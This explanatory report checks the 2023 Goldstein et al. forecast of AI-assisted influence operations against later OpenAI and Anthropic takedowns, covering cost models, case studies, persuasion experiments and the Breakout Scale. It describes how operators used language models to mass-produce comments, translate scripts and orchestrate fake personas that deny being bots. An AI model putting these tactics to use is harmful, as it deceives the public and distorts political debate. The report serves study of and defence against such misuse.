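# The 2023 forecast of AI-assisted influence operations, checked against later takedowns

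## What did the 2023 report predict, and how firmly?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Its message can be true or false, and its operators can work for a government, a party or a company, or act independently. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, posed on social media as Black Americans and as conservative American activists. Some operations target a domestic audience. In 2020, Facebook suspended fake personas linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to President Jair Bolsonaro and his sons. Many operators want to change minds. Others want to rouse people who already agree with them, or to distract from an embarrassing story by filling the discussion with other topics, which hardly depends on the quality of each post.

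The definition is the one in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which tried to predict how language models would change such operations. Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and write new text on request. Of the six authors, Josh Goldstein, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Girish Sastry and Matthew Gentzel at OpenAI, and Renée DiResta at the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Goldstein had begun the project. CSET had already studied how GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, might help disinformation campaigns, as Axios reported in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). In October 2021 the three institutions held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations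 and policy. Months of further research followed, and the authors stressed that the conclusions were their own, not a consensus of the participants. They also warned that some of them might be biased because they worked for AI developers.

The report came out in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it describes earlier models such as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Its survey of leading models stops at September 2022. These models lost coherence over long passages, invented facts and could write only about 1,500 words at a time. The report covers only text, partly because researchers had studied it less than fake images and video, and partly because readers find machine-written text so hard to recognise.

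### Seven predicted changes

Goldstein and colleagues organised their predictions with a framework that the disinformation researcher Camille François proposed in 2019. It separates the actors behind an operation, their behaviour (techniques such as automated accounts or paid clicks) and the content they spread. Any one of these can be deceptive while the others are genuine. For example, real activists sometimes run automated accounts, and fake accounts sometimes spread a true story. The table lists the seven changes, the reason for each and the verb the authors used when summarising that reason.

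| Dimension | Predicted change | Reason | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More actors, of more kinds | Cheaper propaganda attracts people who had stayed out | may |
| Actors | A larger role for hired firms | Firms that automate their writing gain an edge over rivals | may |
| Behaviour | Greater scale | Campaigns grow more easily when a machine writes the text | will |
| Behaviour | Cheaper existing tactics | Costly work, such as testing messages on several platforms, takes less labour | may |
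| Behaviour | New tactics | A model can write for one person in real time, as a chatbot does | may |
| Content | More persuasive messages | A model makes up for an operator's poor grasp of the audience's language and culture | may |
| Content | Propaganda that is harder to discover | New wording each time replaces copypasta, the identical text that gives networks away | will |

The list is based on a view of what held earlier operations back: operators could afford only so many writers and accounts, bad writing failed to convince, and platforms removed the clumsier networks early. A model that writes cheaply, fluently and differently each time might ease all three constraints at once.

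The report supported its claim about new actors with two demonstrations. A researcher took a freely available model, trained it further on posts from the forum 4chan and published more than 30,000 of its posts there. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, the smaller predecessor of GPT-3, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. These cases show that one person can use a language model this way, but not that people whom the cost had kept out of propaganda would now take it up, which is what the report predicted. The claim about hired firms was based on an existing trend of political actors giving more of this work to marketing and public relations companies. Such companies have lawful uses for a language model, so an AI provider that screens its customers would probably accept them.

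On behaviour, Goldstein and colleagues expected models to replace or assist the human writer first, and to make familiar routines cheaper, such as cross-platform testing, in which operators try a message on one platform and carry it to others if it does well. Their predictions of new tactics were more speculative. A website could generate a separate article for every combination of age, sex and region among its readers, which no human staff could write. A chatbot could argue with its targets one at a time. Operators could also flood the channels through which officials hear from the public. There was some evidence for this last tactic. In a field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent over 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, to 7,132 state legislators. The legislators answered both kinds equally often on some topics, and answered GPT-3's only slightly less often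 on others. Goldstein and colleagues had no such result for tailored articles. They wrote that nobody knew how much better a personalised text persuades than one good article for everybody, and that the benefit of tailoring would depend on this.

The report's predictions about content start from the mistakes that expose operators. Investigators have caught fake accounts through a misused idiom, or through a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. A fluent model makes fewer such mistakes, and the report could also draw on an early experiment in which GPT-3's propaganda persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda. Longer articles could expose operators in other ways. The Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran as a front, placed work by invented journalists in sympathetic publications until the "journalists" began to plagiarise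 one another and an editor asked questions. Operators with ties to the Internet Research Agency then hired real freelancers, who looked into their employer and exposed it. A language model removes the need to plagiarise or hire freelancers. The report added, however, that systems for catching automated accounts would rely on other signals once repeated text became rare.

### The cost argument

Cheap text is the premise of four of the seven changes: more actors, stronger hired firms, greater scale and cheaper tactics. Goldstein and colleagues backed it with a short calculation, which uses six quantities:

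- n, the number of posts the operator needs
- w, the hourly wage
- L_h, the number of posts a person can write in an hour
- L_r, the number of AI drafts a person can review in an hour
- p, the share of AI drafts that are good enough to use
- c, the cost of generating one draft

A human campaign of n posts costs n·w/L_h, where w is the hourly wage and L_h is the number of posts a person writes per hour. In an AI-assisted campaign, a person reads every draft and approves or rejects it. If a fraction p of drafts are usable, the operator needs n/p drafts to get n posts. Each draft costs c to generate and w/L_r to review, where L_r is the number of drafts a person reviews per hour, so the campaign costs (n/p)(c + w/L_r).

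For an operator who uses an existing model, c is close to zero. Without it, the AI-assisted campaign is cheaper when w/(p·L_r) is less than w/L_h, which rearranges to

L_r/L_h > 1/p

The left side is how many times faster people review drafts than write them, and the right side is the average number of drafts they must read to find a usable one. The wage cancels out, so low pay shrinks the saving in dollars but does not change which method is cheaper.

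If an operator pays $10 an hour to people who can write 10 posts or review 60 AI drafts in that time, a human-written post costs $1.00. If only a quarter of the drafts are usable, a reviewer still approves 15 posts an hour, at about $0.67 each. The inequality holds because reviewing is 6 times as fast as writing, and each usable post takes only 4 drafts on average. If a better model makes 90% of the drafts usable, the reviewer approves 54 posts an hour, at about $0.19 each. At these speeds, the model breaks even when one draft in six is usable, so even the erratic models of 2022 could reach that threshold on undemanding work.

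Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put real figures into an equation of the same form. Press reports on Russian operations gave wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 tweets to 25 comments an hour, from which Musser estimated that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average. Nobody had measured the speed of review for propaganda, so Musser let it range from 2 to 10 times the speed of writing, roughly what studies of programmers with AI assistants implied. Across 10,000 random draws from these ranges, the model broke even on average when 25% of its drafts were usable. When half were usable, it saved money in almost every draw, according to CSET's *How much money could large language models save propagandists*, Musser's plain-language account of the work. The cost of running the model barely mattered, because a tweet-length draft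 cost about a quarter of a cent at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

If 75% of a model's output were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save more than $3 million, or about two thirds of its writing costs. That volume is realistic for a state. Musser estimates from Twitter's data releases that accounts with ties to Serbia had posted some 17 million tweets by the end of 2021. But the saving is roughly 30 cents a post, so an operator who needs 10,000 posts would save only about $3,000. Musser also concedes that a large network of accounts often costs more to maintain than its content costs to write. If writing takes a fifth of the budget, cutting its cost by two thirds lowers the total by only 13%. The argument is therefore strong for large operators who already have their accounts in place, but much weaker for newcomers, who would have to build everything else first.

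### What the authors left open

Goldstein and colleagues named five "critical unknowns" that would decide how far the changes went:

- New capabilities. Ordinary research might produce skills that operators could borrow, such as persuasion over a long dialogue.
- Models built for influence. Operators might do better with a model that they had trained to persuade, perhaps on data about what people click, than with a general one.
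- Investment. The more governments, firms and rich individuals paid for models of their own, the more chances operators would have to use or steal one.
- Norms. States or industries might come to treat AI propaganda as unacceptable and punish those who made it.
- Easy-to-use tools. In 2022 a user still needed some skill to get good text out of a model, and nobody knew when that would end.

The release of ChatGPT had largely settled the last of these by the time the report appeared. The authors wrote that in 2022 no free online tool could generate state-of-the-art text at scale. They listed a leading model with an easy interface, online and free for anyone, as a possible future change. OpenAI launched something very close to that while they were finishing the text, though a free chat window was a slow way to produce posts in the millions. CyberScoop's coverage of the report also mentioned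 that Microsoft was reportedly about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI.

The 2023 report based one of its predictions on fake profile pictures, which became common in influence operations after websites began to offer AI-generated faces at a click. It said an earlier and broader rise in generated content was likely if text tools became as easy to use. That condition had been met by January 2023, so the prediction should be read as unconditional.

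The longest part of the report covers countermeasures, grouped by four stages at which someone could intervene: when a model is built, when people gain access to it, when its output is spread, and when the audience forms beliefs. The report endorses no particular measure and identifies none that is feasible, safe and highly effective all at once.

### How firm were the claims?

Goldstein and colleagues stated a level of confidence for only one judgement. They had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but immediately added that the exact nature of the use was unclear. They also gave adoption in future operations a "high probability", without a number, and called a significant impact likely. They hedged the rest, describing the whole task as "inherently speculative" and many of their scenarios as "possibilities rather than inevitabilities". Their best-known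 disclaimer, "not intended as explicit forecasts", applies only to the technical developments they expected, such as more reliable and more efficient models, and the unknowns that went with them.

In its announcement, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* (2023), OpenAI concluded that language models "will likely transform online influence operations", a stronger claim than saying they would have a significant impact.

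The 2023 report is firmer in some places than in others. Its summary uses "may" for five of the seven changes, yet the chapter it summarizes opens with the belief that models will improve content, cut costs, increase scale and bring new forms of deception. The firmest predictions are usually about what models make possible. The report states that cheaper text "will" give more actors the capacity to run an operation, but only that more actors "may" find the idea attractive. It also states that models "will" allow varied wording, but does not quite predict that investigators will miss the accounts that post it.

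The seven changes have no dates beyond phrases such as "the medium term", and no probabilities or thresholds. Read literally, a prediction that something "may" happen cannot be wrong. It is fairer to treat each change as a claim about direction and compare operations after 2022 with those before, asking separately whether operators used the new ability and whether it helped them. Predictions worded with "may" deserve less credit than those worded with "will" if they came true, and less blame if they did not. The seven are also not independent. Four of them depend on cheap text mattering, so if it did not matter much, all four are weaker, and if it did, the report made one good prediction there rather than four.

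## Who used language models for propaganda, and for what tasks?

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has reported on the misuse of its models since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and described more than 40 networks, according to that month's threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The total includes hackers and scammers. Only two of the report's seven case studies concern influence operations; the rest cover malware, phishing, fraud and plans for surveillance.

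To build a case, OpenAI's investigators look at what a group of accounts asked ChatGPT to do, then search social media and websites for the resulting text. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places this evidence in the middle of an operation, after the operators get email addresses and social media accounts but before they publish anything. The cases are therefore good evidence of the tasks operators gave a model, but much weaker evidence of who paid for the work.

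### What the record leaves out

OpenAI can monitor only its own models. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) calls it "one AI company among many", and operators also use other companies' models. A Russian operation called Stop News had ChatGPT write instructions for another company's video generator. When OpenAI banned an operation that it named A2Z, some of the group's social media accounts stopped posting for weeks and then resumed. A few of the later posts looked machine-written but did not come from OpenAI's models. Operators can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without being monitored by the developer.

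Nobody knows how many operations go undetected. Goldstein and colleagues warned that the hundred or so operations that Facebook and Twitter removed after 2016 were probably an undercount, since operators try to stay secret. OpenAI also depends on outside leads. Meta's research led it to Stop News, Microsoft's to an Iranian operation and Clemson University's to a network in Rwanda, so OpenAI is more likely to find operators whom others already watch. A request to translate a text or repair a website looks the same from a propagandist as from anyone else, which makes it harder to detect than a request for 200 insults about one politician.

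OpenAI does not publish every case. It described its October 2024 case studies as a sample chosen to show the variety of what it had found. Adding other companies' cases to the total would count some operators twice. For example, in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the people behind A2Z.

The record cannot show whether the number of propagandists grew. There is no comparable count from before 2024. The number of cases also depends on how many people use ChatGPT and how well OpenAI searches, and by October 2024 new tools had cut some steps of its investigations from days to minutes. Most importantly, an old operation that starts using ChatGPT is counted as a new case.

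### More actors, of more kinds

The first large set of cases shows the problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations that the company had stopped in three months:

| Operation | Origin | What the operators used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Short political comments for Telegram; repairing the code of a Telegram bot |
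| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; headlines; turning articles into Facebook posts |
| Spamouflage | China | Posts in several languages; research on social media activity; repairing code for databases and websites |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Writing and translating long articles, headlines and website tags |
| Zero Zeno | Israel (the company STOIC) | Articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and the operation's own websites |

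Doppelganger, Spamouflage and the International Union of Virtual Media were established operations that began using language models. Later reports describe more such operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation that Meta first exposed in 2022. The Iranian operation that Microsoft's research uncovered shared an Instagram account with a 2021 campaign aimed at Scotland.

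Five OpenAI reports, from May 2024, October 2024, June 2025, October 2025 and June 2026, describe 18 influence operations, counting each operation once and leaving out spam and hoaxes. At least five of the 18 were running before ChatGPT existed. Some of the others may be new, but OpenAI usually describes them as "previously unreported", and an operation can be unreported without being new.

Two cases come closest to the newcomers described in the 2023 report. In Rwanda, a network that OpenAI tied to individuals in the country generated thousands of posts praising the ruling party before the 2024 election. The other case, a hoax, is not one of the 18. Someone, probably in the United States, used a model to start arguments with strangers on X about fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the Earth is flat. The account then posted a fake error message that made it look like a Russian bot whose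 ChatGPT credits had run out. This person resembles the 4chan experimenter in the 2023 report more than a propagandist. There is no evidence in either case that the low cost of generating text attracted the people responsible.

The operators are varied, and include people who appear to work for states, marketing firms and partisans, in countries from Russia to the Philippines. The prediction of more actors, and more kinds of actors, can't be tested with this evidence, because Facebook and Twitter had already removed operations from dozens of countries before 2023, and OpenAI chose at least one set of cases to show variety.

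### A larger role for hired firms

Five of the 18 operations look like commercial work. OpenAI named two firms, STOIC in Israel and Comm&Sense in the Philippines, and inferred that the other three were commercial from what the operators asked for. Stop News ran fake news sites aimed at Africa and Britain, but its operators also wrote web copy for a renovation company in St Petersburg and, later, advertisements for unlicensed gambling. A2Z praised the government of Azerbaijan, recommended the United Arab Emirates to investors and took sides in French and American politics, which suggests it had several clients. The fifth, a Chinese group, probably worked at a private technology company that served provincial governments.

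In the Philippine case, OpenAI found that the firm Comm&Sense used ChatGPT throughout its campaign. The firm first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about President Ferdinand Marcos and suggest themes for replies. It then had ChatGPT write comments in bulk on each theme, usually of ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. The comments praised Marcos or mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte, whom some of them called "Princess Fiona". Dozens of accounts posted them under videos on five TikTok channels that the firm had created, and others posted them on Facebook under stories from real news outlets. Finally, the firm asked ChatGPT for statistics on the campaign and a sales pitch about it, probably to show its current client and future ones.

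Comm&Sense also used the model for lawful work, as Goldstein and colleagues had expected of such firms. A minority of its requests were for ordinary marketing copy. The firm seems to have tried several times to return after being banned.

The claim that firms would become more important is harder to support. Politicians were already hiring firms before language models spread, so the five firms among 18 operations might only reflect that older trend. Showing a change would require the share of commercial operations before 2023, counted in the same way. OpenAI has also not published the prices or contracts needed to show that automation gave some firms an edge. The prediction was partly right, because hired firms are prominent users of language models, but nobody has shown that the models enlarged their role.

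### Cheaper existing tactics

In almost every case, operators used a model for work they had previously done by hand, most commonly writing short comments. In "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation, one account would post a comment, often its only one, and others would reply to make it look popular. The group generated 220 comments about Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, for a TikTok video that displayed 199 comments in total, so OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent discussion was probably the group's own. "Tech and Tariffs", a Chinese network that OpenAI exposed in 2026, requested colloquial comments in batches of a specified size, and cartoons that could show President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

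Translation and editing let people work in languages they did not write well. Stop News operators would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT, ask for a video script, have it translated into French, and then request a description and hashtags to help people find the video. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT turn each into a prompt for a video generator. A caption in one video had a French spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which OpenAI took as a sign that nobody who knew French had checked the result.

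A2Z is the best evidence of a large saving in labour. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for fake people, analyse other users' posts, and draft and proofread replies, in at least 11 languages. OpenAI found about 150 A2Z accounts on X and Facebook and suspected there were more. It judged that, without AI, an operation of this size would probably have needed a large team of paid commenters, which would have cost more and made leaks more likely.

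OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the most detailed recent example, "Data Center Bandwagon", which was run by the Chinese group with provincial clients. The group wrote its instructions in Chinese and asked mostly for output in English. Its main theme was the price of electricity. A regional newspaper had reported on rising prices in the auctions that grid operators in parts of the United States use to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The group asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on the report and for comments that blamed data centres and AI for higher household bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted the comics and comments on X, with links to genuine news stories. The group also had the model add text to stock pictures of the electricity market.

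Much of the group's other work was clerical. The group asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage their interactions on several platforms, and used it to pull usernames out of text, add or remove links and arrange data for spreadsheets. The group also harassed Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", though the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li.

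The 2023 equation leaves out the cost of maintaining accounts, which Musser discusses. An operator who also automates logins and record-keeping lowers that cost, so the total saving could be larger than the equation implies.

The 2023 report's example, cross-platform testing, is harder to find. In the nearest match, the Data Center Bandwagon group's documents included a plan to repeatedly test topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, using both ordinary posts and paid advertisements. OpenAI did not report that a model ran the tests.

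The prediction that language models would make existing tactics cheaper is borne out. In many cases, operators chose a model for routine work and kept trying to return after bans, which would make little sense if it saved them nothing. The size of the saving is unknown, because no operator's budget is public and OpenAI's comparison of A2Z with a human team is a judgement rather than a measurement. Some uses probably saved little. When a Chinese operation asked ChatGPT to find niche forums and list common Tibetan names, OpenAI noted that a search engine would have given similar results.

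### New tactics

None of the 18 operations is known to have run a chatbot that argued politics with people one at a time, which was the 2023 report's main example of a new tactic. A2Z came nearest, using a model to write its fake accounts' side of occasional short public exchanges with real people, such as a Turkish argument about Atatürk's legacy. "Bet Bot", a spam network outside the 18, went further and apparently held private conversations of several messages on X. It aimed to send people links to gambling sites, and OpenAI found that its private messages almost never touched on politics.

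Scammers do use models for one-to-one persuasion. According to OpenAI, members of one network, probably in Cambodia, pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as an invented investment expert. Propagandists could have done the same. They may have had less reason to, because a long conversation may bring a scammer the victim's savings but changes at most one mind for a propagandist. They may also have done it undetected, since investigators can search public posts but not private chats.

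There is little sign of the other tactics the 2023 report suggested. OpenAI's five reports describe no articles tailored to individual readers. The Iranian operation wrote articles for websites posing as progressive and for others posing as conservative, but human writers could also have done this. Uncle Spam asked for code to collect user profiles and follower lists, and for help sorting people by their characteristics and affiliations. This could be a first step towards tailored messages, but the examples OpenAI published are ordinary tweets for and against tariffs.

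No operation flooded officials with letters. The closest parallel is a set of Vietnamese-language accounts that generated complaints, apparently to report independent media to Facebook and YouTube. Goldstein and colleagues described an earlier use of this tactic, in which supporters of Tanzania's government made false copyright claims against activists' Twitter accounts in 2021.

The strongest example of a new use is an operator Anthropic banned in 2025, who sold "influence-as-a-service" and ran more than a hundred social media accounts to push clients' political messages. Anthropic found that the operator had used Claude to write posts and also to decide when each fake persona should comment on, like or share real users' posts, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. The system kept a record of each persona's traits,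 past activity and themes, and had them answer with humour or sarcasm if accused of being bots. The system served at least four campaigns.

In a conventional operation, a supervisor or a fixed program makes these choices. A supervisor can follow only a limited number of accounts, and a fixed program tends to behave mechanically. A language model can read each conversation and choose a response that suits the persona. Goldstein and colleagues had mentioned that a model might serve as the "engine" of more humanlike bots, but their list of new tactics concentrated on what a model would write. Their prediction was partly correct, because one clear new tactic did appear, although it was not one they had emphasized.

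OpenAI also described one of Data Center Bandwagon's methods as apparently novel. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and used ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber, urging that a former Chinese police officer speak about the failures of American policy. Using invented fans to steer a real influencer may be new to these operations, but it does not require AI, since a few people with some English could have written the messages.

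### Paperwork, a use that nobody listed

Operators also used language models to write to their superiors and clients. The Sneer Review group had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how the group had built the operation. The review included timelines, target platforms and basic instructions, such as logging in to each account to check that it worked. The activity OpenAI saw on social media closely matched the procedures in the review. The group also requested an essay on how members of China's public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline. Data Center Bandwagon used language models to write and polish its work reports, and Tech and Tariffs used them to edit its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes internal reporting in both of its cases. It was the Russian group's main use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI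 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The seven predicted changes don't include this use. Goldstein and colleagues did write in their conclusions that they expected propagandists to use models "in unforeseen ways", but they meant new methods that operators would invent to get around new defences. They deserve credit for expecting surprises, but less for expecting this kind, because a performance review isn't a way around any defence.

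Investigators can learn an operation's structure and aims from its paperwork, but the paperwork is poor evidence of success. Intelligence agencies have a history of exaggerating the effect of their influence operations for bureaucratic gain, as the 2023 report noted, and language models make flattering reports easier to write. After Microsoft exposed the Iranian operation, a ChatGPT user from the operation asked for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iran's cyber operations were more effective than Russia's or China's.

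### Was AI only added to old methods?

OpenAI has repeatedly drawn the same general conclusion. In May 2024 it wrote that all five operations used AI to some degree but none used it exclusively. In October 2025 it wrote that the groups it banned, including hackers and scammers, were adding AI to existing workflows rather than "building new workflows around AI".

Most of the cases support this. Stop News illustrated its articles with new AI images, but many of its fake accounts had profile pictures of a type that operators have used since at least 2019. Its methods, fake news sites and accounts to promote them, were also familiar. Two Russian fronts of 2026 relied heavily on human writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one, a website of copied academic work promoted by AI-written posts. The other published research by employees who did not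 know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

A2Z is a weaker example of an operation adding AI to an existing routine. Its operators relied on a model at so many stages that when OpenAI cut off their access in June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting and did not resume during the elections in the European Union, Britain and France. Operators with an earlier routine could have gone back to it. If the same people ran the network that Anthropic exposed the next year, they were by then using a model to schedule the accounts' activity as well as to write their posts.

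Whether A2Z contradicts OpenAI's conclusion depends on what counts as a workflow. A2Z used the old tactic of having fake people comment under other people's posts, but it divided the labour in a new way, with a model doing most of what a team of commenters would have done. OpenAI's conclusion is right about the tactics of nearly all 18 operations, but it understates how far one operator had reorganised the work. Hackers have since handed even more of their work to AI. In a passage on cyber operations, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations it covers.

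## Did AI make propaganda more persuasive or spread it further?

The tasks that operators gave to language models are weak evidence of whether the propaganda worked. An operation can publish twice as many articles without making them more persuasive, and even a persuasive article has no effect if nobody reads it. The 2023 report predicted that campaigns would grow in scale and that their messages might become more persuasive, but neither prediction covers how many people would see those messages.

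### Output

The best measurement of output comes from DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of its posts before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. They studied the 22,889 articles it published from April to November of that year. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little except the outlet's name. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere, many of them by Fox News. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover notes about the slant the operators had requested, such as favouring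 Republicans, or a score for the story's importance. The operators had apparently used the model to choose articles as well as rewrite them.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with the busier part of the earlier period, because output had fallen in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that something else changed at the same time, and they had no comparison group because they studied only one site.

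They also concluded that AI helped the site cover more topics, but their main measure doesn't quite show this. They estimated the mix of topics within each article and calculated its entropy, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly over many topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics, but the site as a whole may not have covered more. The change in sources is better evidence. An operator who copies articles needs ones that already have the right slant, while one who uses a model can add the slant to a mainstream report.

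It is less clear that operations had been short of text. Russia's Internet Research Agency, with a staff of 400, published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak around the 2016 election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, and for most of that time it only copied them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because running a fake persona takes more work than pasting an article, but filling a website was already easy.

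DC Weekly existed to launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, and its other articles probably served mainly to make those stories look like journalism. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated one of the invented stories, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The prediction of greater scale held in the one operation where researchers have measured it, but the extra articles were not the ones that spread.

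### Persuasion

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes in full the experiment behind the 2023 report's claim about persuasion. The researchers took six short articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults about the articles' claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Each person rated four claims without reading anything and two after reading an article.

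| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of GPT-3's three articles on each topic, from the edited prompt | 52.7% |

With a little human help, GPT-3 matched the real propaganda. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers picked the best articles by how much respondents agreed after reading them. An operator would have to run a similar test to know which articles to use. The claims were also so obscure that few people would have held firm views on them, and the survey measured agreement straight after respondents read the articles.

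Wack and colleagues ran a similar test with DC Weekly's articles. They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site began using AI and ten published after. Both kinds raised agreement with the article's main claim. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was within the range of chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI let the operators publish more articles that were about as persuasive as before.

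Later experiments tested conversation and found larger effects. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a short written message from the same model. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%, but these methods also made the models less accurate. Adapting the argument to the individual added little, which partly answers the 2023 report's open question about tailored text. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect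 on opposition voters was about 10 points.

These results support the 2023 report's expectation that chatbots could be very persuasive, but OpenAI has not caught anyone using one for political argument. The volunteers had also agreed to a conversation, while a propagandist must first get a stranger to reply.

For articles and posts, whether AI makes propaganda more persuasive depends on what text it replaces. DC Weekly's model replaced text from established outlets, so there was little room to improve. The prediction was about operators who write badly in their audience's language, and for them a gain is plausible. In Goldstein's experiment, people rated GPT-3's writing at least as highly as the real propaganda, which contained typing and grammar mistakes. In an interview with Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta and Goldstein, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, contrasted the misused slang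 and copied material of older fake accounts with the more convincing language that AI can produce. But operators don't always get that benefit. The analytics company Graphika studied nine large operations that had adopted AI and found that they often used it badly, according to *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), an NBC News story.

### Reach and the Breakout Scale

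More text could also persuade through repetition, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that operators could exploit this by having AI reword one message for many accounts. This tactic would still depend on people seeing the posts.

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation spreads. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he became an investigator at the company. "Breakout" means that content spreads from the community where operators planted it to other, genuine communities.

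| Category | Meaning | Some of OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | Iranian tweets, 2025; Data Center Bandwagon, June 2026 |
| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it | The highest rating in May 2024; Stop News, as revised in October 2025; Iranian comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one | Stop News, as first rated in October 2024; International Burke Institute, August 2026 (low end) |
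| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the content | Iranian false bylines, October 2026 |
| 5 | Politicians or celebrities amplify it | Dark Clark, October 2026 |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

None of the five operations in the May 2024 report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI said at the time that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. It found that in January 2025 an Iranian operation's account on X was following 895 others and had 157 followers. Another Iranian operation posed as Latinos, and OpenAI reported that its tweets typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes. As late as June 2026, PC Gamer reported, the campaign against American data centres was in Category 1.

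The first Category 5 came only four months later, so the ratings don't show a steady improvement as models got better. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's explanation, based on the 30 influence operations OpenAI had exposed by then, that operations that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Operations can get into such outlets by paying as well as by writing well. A likely Chinese group had ChatGPT write articles that news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador then published, often on the same day. At least one was labeled "sponsored", and OpenAI suspected that payment was involved.

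OpenAI has an interest in keeping these ratings low, since a low rating implies that its product did little harm, and Nimmo, who invented the scale, works there. But the scale was public before he joined, and other people can apply it to the same posts and articles. OpenAI also gave its highest rating so far to an operation that used its own model, although exposing a major operation reflects well on its investigators.

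Outside research has already led OpenAI to correct one rating. OpenAI put Stop News in Category 3 because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). This correction made the company's product look less harmful, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would raise a rating as readily.

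Whoever applies it, the scale measures only the furthest point that an operation's content reached, so one remark by one politician is enough for Category 5, however few people hear it. DC Weekly's yacht story would also qualify, and that site was using GPT-3 in 2023. So although Dark Clark is the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted, it is not the first one to use AI.

### Three false fronts

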